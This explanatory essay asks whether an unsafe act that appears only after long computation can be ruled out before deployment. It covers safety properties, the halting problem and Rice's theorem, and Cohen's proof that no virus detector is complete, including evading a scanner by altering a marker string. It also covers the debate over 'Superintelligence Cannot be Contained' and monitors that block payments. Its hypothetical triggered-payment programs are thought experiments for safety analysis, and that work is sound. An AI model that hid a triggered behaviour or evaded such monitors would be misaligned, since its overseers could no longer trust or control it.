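# Can unsafe behaviour that appears only after long computation be ruled out in advance?

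## What does it mean to rule out unsafe behaviour in advance?

Ruling out unsafe behaviour in advance means establishing, before anyone relies on a program, that it will never do a specified forbidden thing, however long it runs. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol. But from the 1960s onwards, other researchers developed ways to prove that an individual program never makes a particular mistake. Both lines of research now extend to machine learning, where training produces procedures that nobody wrote line by line, and the people who deploy one may have seen only a short stretch of its behaviour.

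Suppose a small firm uses an agent (a program that acts on someone's behalf) to pay its bills. The agent reads invoices as they arrive, keeps a running total and sends payment orders to the bank. So far it has paid invoices in the order they came, but it is about to adopt a scheduling routine that picks which invoice to pay and when. The routine consists of a few million numbers, set by training on several years of old invoices. The owner has set one rule, which is that total spending, counted from the day the routine takes over, must never go above $10,000. Any payment that takes the total over that limit is an unsafe act.

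A program is a finite set of instructions that a machine can follow. Each time the machine carries out one instruction, it takes a step. Each step changes the program's state, which is everything the machine has stored plus its place in the instructions. A run is one execution of the program, counted in steps from its start. The program halts if the run reaches a final step, after which the program does nothing more. The scheduling routine is a learned algorithm, meaning that training or search produced it and nobody wrote it line by line. It is still a program, because the machine combines those millions of numbers by fixed rules of arithmetic, so theorems about all programs apply to it. Integration is the moment when the agent starts to use the routine as part of itself.

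### Safety properties

The spending limit is a safety property. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, used that name for a statement that something will not happen, and "liveness property" for a statement that something must happen. Earlier proof methods dealt with programs that compute an answer and stop, but few of the algorithms Lamport cared about were supposed to stop, as he recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024). A program that never delivers a final answer cannot be judged by whether that answer is correct, so he needed both kinds of property to state what the program may and may not do as it runs.

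Lamport himself made the notion of safety exact in 1984. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, restated it in a slightly different form and added an exact definition of liveness. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, and a run that halts as a sequence whose final state repeats for ever. A property is then simply a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. (For the agent, that means every stream of invoices that could come in, including the strange ones.) Write $\sigma$ for a run, $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ states and $P$ for the property. $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

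$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

This means that if a run breaks the rule, it does so by some definite point, and no continuation $\beta$ can undo the violation. The spending limit is a rule of this kind. If it is broken, a particular payment took the total past $10,000, and even if the supplier refunds the money the next morning, the total will still have exceeded the limit.

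"Every valid invoice eventually gets paid" is a liveness property, which Alpern and Schneider define as one that can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of execution. Even if the landlord's invoice has sat unpaid for forty years, the routine might pay it tomorrow, so the requirement hasn't been violated. With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property. If every invoice must be paid within thirty days, a violation can be observed on day thirty-one.

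Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a routine that never pays anyone stays within the limit. The owner also wants the bills paid, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property that must both hold. The question of unsafe behaviour concerns only the safety property.

Ruling out unsafe behaviour in advance also requires a list of unsafe acts written before the run begins. It does not cover harms that nobody thought to list, such as a routine that stays under $10,000 by paying a fraudster and ignoring the tax office. Mathematics will not settle disputes over what belongs on the list either, since Alpern and Schneider concede that "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts.

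### Why a clean record proves so little

Let $S_t$ be the total spent after step $t$. A run respects the limit if $S_t \le 10{,}000$ for every $t$. One step at which the inequality fails is enough to show that a run breaks the limit, and the log up to that step is complete evidence. Showing that a run respects the limit requires the inequality to hold at every step, including all future ones. *Pretending Atomicity* (Lamport and Schneider, 1989) states that an infinite run satisfies a safety property exactly when every finite initial segment of it does. A log of a million steps within the limit confirms this for the first million segments, but not for longer ones.

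A program's first unsafe step can come after hundreds of millions of harmless ones. One example uses a problem from number theory that was not devised for this purpose. Counting repeats, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. In 1919 George Pólya asked whether, for every $n$ from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to $n$ have an odd number of prime factors, counted this way. The pattern first fails at $n$ = 906,150,257. A routine could check one value of $n$ after another and send $12,000 to a stranger when the pattern fails. Its log would contain no unsafe step for more than 900 million checks. The condition that starts a previously absent behaviour, here the failure of the pattern, is called its trigger.

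A clean run can rule out later unsafe behaviour in at least two cases. If the run has halted, nothing more will happen in it, so a clean log covers the whole run. If the program receives no new input and its complete state is identical to its state at an earlier step, it will repeat the same steps forever, so one clean cycle is enough. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that such repeating loops are the easy part of non-stopping behaviour for this reason. The hard part is computation that continues without repeating. They describe a program that searches for larger and larger twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) and adds a digit to its output for each new pair. Nobody knows whether the pairs ever run out. If they do, the program will keep searching through new numbers forever, and its state will never show that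 the search is hopeless.

### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

In computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what procedures can and cannot work out, a question is decidable if one procedure always finishes with the correct yes or no for every case in a stated class. For example, whether a stack of invoices adds up to more than $10,000 is decidable, because adding up the invoices and comparing the total with $10,000 always gives the answer.

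A question is semi-decidable if there is a procedure that always finishes when the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. For example, a customer who checks her account every morning will find out when a refund arrives, but if it is never going to arrive, she cannot learn that by checking. The standard example in mathematics is the search for a proof. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes a procedure that goes through all strings of symbols, shortest first, and tests whether each is a proof of a given sentence. It finds a proof if there is one and otherwise searches forever. Someone watching the search cannot tell whether it will end. *Semi Recursiveness* makes the same point about procedures in general, noting that one that is still running may never stop or may stop in a couple of trillion years.

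The question "Will this program ever act unsafely?" is at least semi-decidable, because running the program and watching it will eventually reveal any violation. If the program might meet many different streams of invoices, we can run it for a few steps on one, then a few steps on that one and another, and keep adding more streams, so that every finite stretch of every case is eventually checked. But if the program never acts unsafely, as its owner hopes, this method can never confirm it.

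Turing's theorem implies that no procedure can finish with "safe" for every safe program and for no others. If one existed, we could run it alongside the watching method and wait for whichever finished, so the question would be decidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) states the general fact that a question is decidable exactly when its yes cases and its no cases are both semi-decidable. Turing's theorem applies to all programs at once and leaves a good deal open about any individual program.

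### Halting is a separate matter

Whether a program halts does not determine whether it is safe, although it is easy to equate the two because the famous theorem in this area concerns halting. Four small programs show the difference.

| | Never acts unsafely | Acts unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Halts** | Pays an electricity bill of $80 and stops | Pays an invoice for $12,000 and stops |
| **Runs for ever** | Reads the inbox over and over, and pays an invoice only if the new total would be $10,000 or less | Checks Pólya's pattern number by number, sends $12,000 when it first fails, and goes on counting |

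So a guarantee that the scheduling routine will stop does not show whether it will overspend before stopping. Nor would a proof that it never stops be a reason to reject it, since some agents, such as one that handles invoices as they arrive, should keep running.

The theory did not originally treat halting as success. Hamkins and Nenu stress that Turing's own machines were meant to run for ever, since their job was to print the endless digits of a number, and the word "halt" does not occur in his 1936 paper. According to *Turing and the Halting Problem* (2007), the logician Stephen Kleene redefined the machines in lectures from 1941 onwards, so that the ones that stopped counted as successful. Turing did treat a problem much closer to the owner's worry, which is whether a given program will ever print a given symbol. If the symbol stands for a forbidden payment order, this is the same question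 as the owner's.

Lamport's main example in 1977 belongs in the bottom left cell of the table. Two processes share a buffer, a storage area with room for at most $b$ messages. A producer puts messages in and a consumer takes them out, and each one jumps back to the beginning when it reaches the end of its instructions, so neither ever stops. The forbidden events are putting a message into a full buffer and taking one from an empty buffer. Lamport attached a condition to each point in the two processes, checked that the conditions were true at the start, and then checked that no single step of either process could make a true one false. This proof, which takes up a couple of pages, shows that the number of messages stays between 0 and $b$ for as long as the processes run. A statement that is true at the start and that every step keeps true is called an invariant.

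### Three things "ruled out" can mean

Lamport's result is an example of the strongest sense of the phrase, in which someone has proved the unsafe act impossible. The proof covers every step and every permitted input, and nobody has to run the program to obtain it. The *Computability and Complexity* entry gives another example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem (positive whole numbers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ and $n$ greater than 2) and stops when it finds one. For more than three centuries no mathematician could say whether such a program would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem established that it would not, so a version set to pay out $12,000 on finding a counterexample would never do so. Such proofs still depend on assumptions. Lamport assumes that a process reads or sets a shared variable in one indivisible operation, and his argument would need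 repair on hardware where that is false.

A weaker sense is showing that the unsafe act is improbable. The owner might run a copy of the routine on a thousand simulated years of invoices and find no overspending. This supports a numerical estimate of how likely overspending is, but the estimate depends on the kind of invoices simulated and the length of the runs. The program that checks Pólya's pattern would pass any set of tests that stopped before its trigger.

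The owner can also rule out the act by preventing it during the run. A monitor is a mechanism that watches a run and can block an act or end the run. It could hold the only key to the bank account and block any order that would push the total past $10,000. This requires no prediction about the routine. Even if the routine issues the forbidden order on its first day, the payment will not go through, provided the monitor works and there is no other way to access the money.

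People who argue about whether unsafe behaviour "can be ruled out" often mean different things by the phrase, and can all be right. A theorem that certain proofs are impossible doesn't stop us from preventing harm by restricting what a system can access, for example by locking a bank account. Nor does a good test score prove that a system is safe.

"In advance" means before integration and without carrying out the full run. An engineer may study the routine's stored numbers, prove what she can about them, or run a copy for a million steps on last year's invoices while it is not connected to a bank. She may also install a monitor, since she makes that decision before integration, even though any blocking happens later. She may not let the routine run its whole course and then report what it did. That would be impossible for a routine that never halts, and impractical for one that halts after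 thirty years of computation, because the firm wants to start using it much sooner.

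## Can one procedure decide for every program whether it will ever act unsafely?

Nobody can write a checker that reads the text of any program and always finishes, however long it takes, with a correct verdict on whether that program will ever overspend. The owner of the firm would like to buy one so that she doesn't have to pay an engineer to study every new routine from scratch. The proof that this is impossible starts from Turing's theorem about halting and turns every question about halting into a question about overspending.

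### The halting argument

Suppose there is a halting decider, $H$. It takes the text of a program $p$ and an input $x$, and it always finishes, returning "halts" if $p$ halts on $x$ and "runs for ever" if it doesn't. We set no limit on the time or memory that $H$ or the programs it examines can use.

A program's text is a string of symbols, so one program can take another as its input. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) point out in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that compilers routinely do this when they translate programs into machine instructions, and a compiler can even compile itself.

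With $H$ available, a programmer could write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program $p$ and does the following:

1. It runs $H$ to find out whether $p$ halts when $p$ gets its own text as input.
2. If $H$ returns "halts", $D$ goes into an endless loop.
3. If $H$ returns "runs for ever", $D$ stops.

So $D$ does the opposite of whatever $H$ predicts for $p$:

$$D(p)\ \text{halts} \iff H(p,p)=\text{“runs for ever”} \iff p(p)\ \text{does not halt}.$$

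This holds for every program $p$, including $D$ itself, so $D$ halts on its own text exactly when it doesn't. If it halts, $H$ must have returned "halts", and step 2 should have sent $D$ into the loop. If it doesn't halt, $H$ must have returned "runs for ever", and step 3 should have stopped it. Given $H$, writing $D$ takes only a few more lines, so the mistake must be the assumption that $H$ exists.

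Englert and colleagues note that any proposed halting decider must fail in one of three ways. It predicts that a program will halt when it runs forever, predicts that it will run forever when it halts, or gives no answer. Running $p$ and waiting can fail in the third way. They add that every candidate fails on infinitely many cases. If it failed on only finitely many, a finite table of corrections would turn it into a correct halting decider, which cannot exist.

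Turing's original 1936 proof was longer and led to the owner's question rather than the halting problem. He called a machine "circle-free" if it prints digits for ever, and first showed that no machine can decide which machines are circle-free. If one could, he could build a machine that goes through the circle-free machines in order and prints the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second, and so on. When this machine reached its own description, it would have to imitate itself to find the next digit. The imitation would reach the same point and have to start another imitation, so the digit would never appear, which contradicts the assumption that the machine prints for ever.

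Turing then supposed that a machine $E$ could tell whether any given machine $M$ ever prints a 0. $M$ can be altered to make a series of copies, where the first copy prints a different mark in place of $M$'s first 0, the second does so for the first two 0s, and so on. If $M$ prints only finitely many 0s, some copy prints none. A further machine, $G$, could apply $E$ to each copy in turn and print a 0 whenever it finds a copy that prints none. Applying $E$ to $G$ would then show whether $M$ prints infinitely many 0s. The same method works for 1s, and the two results together would show whether $M$ is circle-free, which Turing had just proved impossible to decide in general. So neither $E$ nor the owner's checker can exist.

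### From halting to a forbidden payment

There is a shorter way to reach the same conclusion, and it works for almost any forbidden act. Take any program $M$ and any input $x$, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It simulates $M$ on $x$, one step at a time, entirely within its own memory.
2. If the simulation reaches a final step, it sends $12,000 to a stranger.

This program can be written mechanically by filling $M$ and $x$ into a fixed template, and nobody has to run it. It overspends if $M$ halts on $x$ and otherwise never pays anyone. It ignores its invoices, so it doesn't matter whether the checker judges it on one stream of invoices or on all of them.

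Now suppose the owner has her checker. To find out whether $M$ halts on $x$, we fill in the template and run the checker on the resulting program. If the checker reports that the program will overspend, $M$ halts on $x$; otherwise, $M$ runs for ever. The checker would therefore let us decide the halting problem, which no procedure can do, so the checker cannot exist. Mathematicians call this kind of argument a reduction, because it reduces a known unsolvable problem to the new one.

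This works only if the simulation is harmless. Suppose $M$ pays out $12,000 at its third step and then loops for ever. If the template ran $M$ with a live connection to the bank, the new program would overspend even though $M$ never halts. The checker would correctly report overspending, and we would wrongly conclude that $M$ halts. So when the simulated $M$ issues a payment order, the simulator only records it in memory, and no order reaches the bank until step 2.

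The program that sends $12,000 when Pólya's pattern fails fits this template. $M$ is the search for the first failure, and the program sends the money when that search halts. A checker that was right about every program of this form could settle any open mathematical problem that comes down to whether a search ever succeeds, such as whether there are any twin primes beyond a given number.

### Rice's theorem

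Many writers cite a different result, Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns the function a program computes, which maps each input on which the program halts to the program's output and has no value for inputs on which the program runs for ever. A property of such functions is trivial if every computable function has it or none does. As Fox (2024) states the theorem in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, a property of computable functions is decidable if and only if it is trivial. So no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it squares its input or whether it ever returns 7.

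The proof uses the same template with a different second step. Take any non-trivial property, and suppose that the function undefined on every input lacks it. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.) Choose a program $b$ whose function has the property. The new program first simulates $M$ on $x$ and discards the result, then runs $b$ on its own input. If $M$ halts on $x$, the new program computes the same function as $b$. If $M$ runs for ever, the new program never returns anything. A decider for the property would therefore decide whether $M$ halts on $x$.

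Overspending, however, is not a property of the function a program computes, because two programs can return the same outputs for the same inputs but do different things while running. Fox describes a machine that writes a secret on its tape, where anyone watching could read it, then erases it and computes exactly what a harmless machine would have computed. Similarly, a scheduling routine could send $12,000 to a stranger and then return a sensible schedule.

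If a program never halts, the function it computes leaves out everything the owner cares about. The program that rereads the inbox and stays within the limit never halts, and neither does the one that pays out when Pólya's pattern fails and then goes on counting. Both compute the function with no values, although only the first is safe.

Rice's theorem does not extend to every question about what happens during a run. For example, whether a program sends a payment within its first thousand steps on a given input is a non-trivial question about its run, but we can answer it by running the program for a thousand steps. We therefore need the direct reduction from halting, which counts a payment whenever it occurs in the run and does not use the final output.

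### Listing the unsafe programs

Watching a program until it breaks the limit also works for all programs at once. The procedure orders all possible program texts, shortest first, and orders the inputs the same way. At stage $n$, it runs each of the first $n$ programs for $n$ steps on each of the first $n$ inputs, and lists any program that has overspent. If program $i$ overspends on input $j$ at step $k$, it will be on the list by stage $\max(i, j, k)$. The list grows forever and eventually includes every unsafe program, but never includes a safe one.

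No procedure can list every safe program, because that list and the list of unsafe programs could together be used to decide whether any given program is safe. Partial lists are possible. One could contain every program that has no means of sending a payment, and another every program that somebody has proved safe. But any procedure that lists only safe programs will miss some of them, however long it runs.

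### Computer viruses

We can construct a safe program that a given checker misses, using a method that Fred Cohen devised in the 1980s for the practical problem of computer viruses. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. The first virus took eight hours to write. In five trials on a Unix system, the virus gave the attacker full control in under an hour each time, and once in under five minutes. The administrators then banned further experiments.

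Cohen asked whether a detector could identify viruses by examining their text. For any proposed detector, he described a program that runs the detector on the program's own text and infects other programs only if the result is "not a virus". The detector is therefore wrong about this program whichever answer it returns. This proof does not use the halting problem.

The same construction works when the unsafe act is a payment. A verifier is a procedure that examines a program and labels it safe, unsafe or undetermined. A sound verifier never labels an unsafe program safe, and a complete verifier labels every safe program safe. For any sound verifier, we can write a routine that runs the verifier on the routine's own text, sends $12,000 if the verdict is "safe", and stops if it is anything else. The verifier can't label this routine safe, because the routine would then pay and the verdict would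 be false. So the verifier returns one of the other two verdicts or never finishes, and in each case the routine pays nothing. The routine is therefore safe, but the verifier doesn't label it safe. This means no sound verifier is complete, even if it may return "undetermined" for any number of programs.

An engineer who knows that the verifier is sound can use this argument to conclude that the routine is safe. She could then add the routine to the verifier as a special case, but somebody could write a new routine against the modified verifier. Cohen described the same back-and-forth with viruses. His sample virus marked infected files with the line "1234567". A scanner could catch it by looking for that line, but an attacker could get past the scanner by changing the line to "123456". Cohen wrote that some scheme can detect any particular virus, but no scheme can detect every virus.

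Cohen also showed that no procedure can always tell whether two altered versions of a virus are equivalent. For any proposed procedure, one can write two versions that each run it on the pair and then make its answer wrong. If the result is "equivalent", one prints 1 and the other prints 0, and if the result is "different", they behave identically. Since exact detection was impossible, he suggested that defenders might accept some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others.

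### A railway switch

Englert and colleagues argued against the claim that engineers could make autonomous weapons behave ethically by programming the laws of war into them. They wanted a case in which one choice is clearly right, all the information is available and nothing happens by chance, but no computer can always find the right choice. In their story, an engineer with a criminal past delivers the software for a railway switch. The software might send a train onto a track where people are working, either on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals. She hands over the source code, and a robot has to decide whether to release her or keep her in custody.

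If the software could loop for ever, this would be the halting problem again. So in one version of the story she also promises that the software always finishes quickly, within $c \cdot n + c$ steps on any input of length $n$, for some fixed number $c$. Englert and colleagues prove that the robot's question is undecidable even if the promise is true. No procedure can tell, for every program of this kind, whether some input will make it carry out a given instruction.

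Suppose the scheduling routine receives invoices in batches. Given a batch of $n$ invoices, it simulates some program $M$ on some input $x$ for $n$ steps. If $M$ halts within those steps, the routine sends 12,000 dollars to a stranger. Otherwise, it stops without paying. Every run ends promptly, and the owner can test any particular batch by running it. But some batch triggers the payment if and only if $M$ halts on $x$. If $M$ halts at step 40 million, every batch of fewer than 40 million invoices is harmless. The difficulty now is that there are infinitely many possible batches.

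A robot guard that always reaches a decision will therefore sometimes be wrong, while waiting for certainty would mean holding some honest engineers forever. Englert and colleagues do not say whether a human guard could do better. They also worry that governments might use the theorem as an excuse, by describing a war crime as a provably unavoidable malfunction. They recommend, among other things, that the producer of such a system be required to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification.

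### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known use of the argument is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues. They had already published the theorem in a preprint in July 2016. They took the term "superintelligence" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a machine much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. They define containment using two procedures. $\mathit{Harm}(R, D)$ determines whether running program $R$ on input $D$, the state of the world, will harm humans. $\mathit{Control}(R, D)$ calls $\mathit{Harm}(R, D)$, then disables the program if it is harmful and lets it run if it isn't.

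Their proof uses the same reduction as the payment example, but with a different forbidden act. A program called $\mathit{HaltHarm}$ runs a Turing machine $T$ on an input $I$ and then executes an explicit instruction to harm humans. Because $T$ is cut off from the outside world, it can't do any damage itself, so harm occurs exactly when $T$ halts. If $\mathit{Harm}$ were always correct, it would solve the halting problem.

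$\mathit{Control}$ fails because it can't act until $\mathit{Harm}$ returns a result. Suppose $\mathit{Harm}$ works by simulating the program in isolation, which Alfonseca and colleagues consider necessary because the check itself must not hurt anyone. If the program would do harm at some step, the simulation reaches that step and $\mathit{Control}$ disables the program. If the program would run harmlessly for ever, the simulation never ends, so $\mathit{Control}$ never allows the program to start. A deadline for $\mathit{Harm}$ would end the wait, but some of its answers would then be wrong.

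The title overstates the theorem. The proof does not rule out a version of $\mathit{Control}$ that disables every program, which would prevent all harm from them. It fails the definition only because it also disables harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss sealing a superintelligence off completely, but object that we would lose its benefits.

Fox criticises a different part of the paper, where Alfonseca and colleagues cite Rice's theorem as showing that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, with "harm humans" as an example. Fox is right that this is too broad, since having exactly ten states is a non-trivial property and anyone can check it by counting the states. He also concludes that the decidability of containment remains open once the definition covers what happens during a run. That doesn't follow for a precisely defined forbidden act, because $\mathit{HaltHarm}$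 does not depend on Rice's theorem, and the reduction works whenever a program can carry out a harmless simulation first and commit the act afterwards.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their proof from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could simulate any program on any input. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts the proof "but only for arbitrary programs". *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that the proof does not rule out practical work on safety.

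These proofs show that any procedure for classifying programs as "safe" or "unsafe" will return the wrong verdict, or never return one, for at least one program. That program may be different for each procedure.

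## Does that result settle the question for the one algorithm about to be added?

Turing's theorem does not settle whether the firm's scheduling routine will overspend. It concerns procedures that have to be right about every program, and the owner is asking about one. Some writers nevertheless conclude that nobody can know such a thing about a learned algorithm in advance. Their argument goes like this:

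1. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever act unsafely.
2. A learned algorithm is in effect an arbitrary program, because nobody wrote it line by line or designed it so that people could understand it.
3. So nobody can know before integration whether a learned algorithm is safe.

### Landry's alien message and Yampolskiy's worst case

The philosopher Forrest Landry explained his version on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show in March 2023 (*Transcript of EP 181*). He imagines that a radio telescope picks up a message from an alien civilisation. Somebody has to judge whether it is safe to read, since it might act like a computer virus or prepare the way for an invasion. Landry treats the message as one program and the safety check as another that examines it. He then cites Rice's theorem to conclude that no method can establish whether an arbitrary message is safe, and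 that predicting what an AI system will do is impossible even in principle.

Landry also argues that to keep a system safe, people would have to know its inputs, model its workings, predict its outputs, compare them with a standard of safety, and constrain the system when it falls short. He holds that none of these is always possible, sometimes for mathematical reasons and sometimes because of physical limits such as quantum uncertainty, and that failing at any one of them would make the effort hopeless. But something that is not always possible may still be possible for a particular system. Even if nobody can know every input to every system, the owner may know that her routine receives only invoices.

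The alien message is also a harder case than the scheduling routine. Its senders may be hostile, and they could have written it to pass whatever check they expected us to use, as virus writers do. The routine came from training on old invoices, so unless somebody tampered with the training, nobody shaped it to defeat a particular check.

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022) similarly argues that the problem of controlling advanced AI has no solution, and that we can hope only for AI that is safer, not completely safe. He doesn't consider that good enough when human survival is at stake. Part of his argument is that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before trying to solve it, yet nobody has published a proof that the control problem is solvable even in principle.

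Yampolskiy studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would also cover easier cases. Remmelt Ellen has made a related argument about systems that keep learning. However, an impossibility result for the hardest case would not carry over to easier ones. Yampolskiy accepts that anyone can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and he calls such a program "fully controllable, explainable and safe". He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. The scheduling routine lies somewhere between tic-tac-toe and a superintelligence, and we cannot work out where from an argument about the worst case.

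### From every program to one program

The usual reply to the pessimists is that a theorem about all programs doesn't stop anyone from proving something about one of them. CSER compared this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are otherwise rather pessimistic, reply similarly in an essay for a competition on the future of AI that engineers build reliable calculators even though no method can tell, for every program, whether it will behave like a calculator on every input.

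The pessimists' argument uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In the theorem, an arbitrary program can be any program, including one written to defeat the procedure. When people call a learned algorithm arbitrary, they mean that they know little about it so far, and the theorem does not show that they can't learn more.

Strictly speaking, the question about a single program is always decidable. Consider two procedures, one that always prints "safe" and one that always prints "unsafe". One of them is correct about the scheduling routine. The question is also decidable for any finite collection of programs. If the routine consists of a few million 16-bit numbers, then only finitely many routines of that form exist, and a table with the right verdict for each would decide them all. Such a table exists mathematically, but nobody knows its contents. So the owner's difficulty is finding a reason to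 believe one verdict over the other, not undecidability.

A developer who trains many candidate programs can keep out the unsafe ones without classifying them all. She can accept only the candidates that a sound verifier labels safe and discard the rest, including harmless ones that it labels undetermined. She may lose many good routines this way, and conceivably all of them, but no unsafe one will get through. This answers some pessimists' objection that a proof about one program is of little use in practice, because separating safe candidates from unsafe ones, whatever they turn out to be, looks like the undecidable problem again.

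Engineers can also choose a design because they can prove things about it. CSER recommends writing code so that it is easier to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues extended their proof to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine might run any program as a subroutine. CSER rejects this assumption, arguing that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary either.

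Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this restriction is realistic. They think a highly intelligent system could probably simulate any program, and they cite a 2023 result that language models with an external memory already can. They argue that, strictly speaking, one can show safety only for systems that lack this ability, and that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to use the system.

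They are right about the burden of proof, but their claim about simulation is too strong. A program with no connection to the bank will never send a payment, whatever it simulates. The reduction from halting fails if nothing in the simulation can affect whether a payment goes out.

### What training selects for

Training usually starts from random numbers and adjusts them little by little to reduce the errors on a set of examples, so it does not pick a program at random. We therefore know that the scheduling routine belongs to the small minority of possible routines that handle old invoices well. A routine that spends its time checking Pólya's pattern would be odd to find among them, because checking the pattern does nothing to improve the schedule.

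But training doesn't select for provability either. Suppose two routines produce equally good schedules on the old invoices, but one has a two-page safety proof and the other has none that anybody could find. That difference doesn't affect which one training selects.

Some people turn this into a stronger argument, that nobody can train a network first and prove it safe later. They say that a trained network is an uninterpreted mass of numbers, and that programmers who produce provably correct software plan for correctness from the beginning rather than writing something quickly and repairing it afterwards. They add that training measures how often the output is right on the test examples, not whether it must be right on all possible inputs.

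The observation about software practice is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't prove impossibility. Nobody has interpreted the numbers yet, but someone may. We also know exactly what the machine does with them, down to each multiplication, which is more than we know about most things we try to predict. Some safety proofs hardly involve the numbers. If the routine can only choose the next invoice, and a few handwritten lines of code block any payment that would break the limit, the proof is mostly about those lines.

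A learned algorithm is therefore an arbitrary program only in the sense that nobody chose it for having a proof. How much this matters depends on how often such programs are hard to analyse.

### How well do tools handle ordinary programs?

Most programmers do not choose their programs for provability either, and researchers have measured how well automatic tools work on those programs. A termination prover tries to show that a program halts on every input, typically by looking for a quantity that shrinks each time the program repeats a loop and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of invoices left in a pile. In the 2000s Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko developed a prover called Terminator and applied it to Windows device drivers, which let Windows operate printers and other hardware. In 2011 they argued that proving termination is often possible despite Turing's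 theorem.

The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) now compares such tools. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the 2026 contest ran 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks in the programming language C. Each task pairs a program with one of six properties, such as always terminating. PROTON won the termination category, ahead of UAutomizer and AProVE (SV-COMP, 2026).

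Another of the six properties is that the program never calls a given function. If that function sends a forbidden payment, this is the property the owner wants to check. A tool earns two points for correctly confirming that the function is never called and one for correctly finding that it can be. CPAchecker won this category with 12,866 of 23,331 possible points. VeriAbsL, which had no active team, scored 14,404 but was not among the ranked winners. These scores don't show the share of programs solved, because tools lose points for wrong answers and the contest weights its subcategories, but the best tools still fell well short of the maximum.

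The difficulty varied widely by kind of program. In the subcategory "ProductLines", a tool called Nacpa got all 929 points. In "Hardware", Nacpa scored the highest of any tool, with 450 points out of 1,951.

We can't use these contests to estimate how many programs are beyond all analysis. Every task comes with an expected answer, so the collection contains only programs that somebody believes they have already settled. The programs are also C code, much of it written by people for a purpose that a reader can recognise. The results show that undecidability doesn't make analysing real programs hopeless, but they are little evidence about whether we can analyse a few million trained numbers.

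Language models can do surprisingly well at the same task. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave several models 2,328 programs from the termination category of the 2025 contest. About two thirds halt on every input, and the rest can run forever. A model earned two points for correctly answering that a program always halts and one for correctly answering that it may run forever, provided it also gave valid evidence. It lost 16 points for wrongly answering "may run forever" and 32 for wrongly answering "always halts".

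Because models often give different answers to the same question, Sultan and colleagues drew ten answers per program and counted a verdict only when all ten agreed. Under this rule, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them behind only PROTON. GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before answering, scored 546 under the same rule and −5,145 with one answer per program.

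The models were much worse at justifying their answers. To support an answer of "may run forever", they had to give a graph describing an endless path through the program, which UAutomizer then checked. They did not have to give evidence for "always halts". Only 41.4 per cent of GPT-5's correct "may run forever" verdicts came with a valid graph, and 40.7 per cent of Claude's. Accuracy also fell as programs got longer.

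Both leading models date from 2025, and later ones may well do better. But the contest publishes its programs, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Either way, a correct verdict without a proof gives the owner a reason for confidence, which is stronger the more her routine resembles the test programs, but it does not rule anything out the way Lamport's invariant did.

### A program that standard mathematics cannot settle

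For some individual programs, the correct verdict cannot be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, from which mathematicians can derive almost all of their results. If ZFC is consistent, one example is a program that searches through every possible ZFC proof and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1.

If ZFC is consistent, meaning that its axioms do not lead to a contradiction, the program will search forever. But if ZFC could prove that the program never halts, it could also prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot do that. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the program never halts.

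bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives an argument of the same kind that does not rely on Gödel's result. Take a program $M$ that searches for a proof of the statement $F$, "$M$ never halts", and stops if it finds one. Assume that whatever the axioms prove is true.

- If $F$ were false, $M$ would halt. It halts only on finding a proof of $F$, so $F$ would be true, which is a contradiction. Therefore $F$ is true.
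- Since $F$ is true, $M$ never halts, so it never finds a proof of $F$. As it would eventually reach any proof there was, $F$ has no proof.

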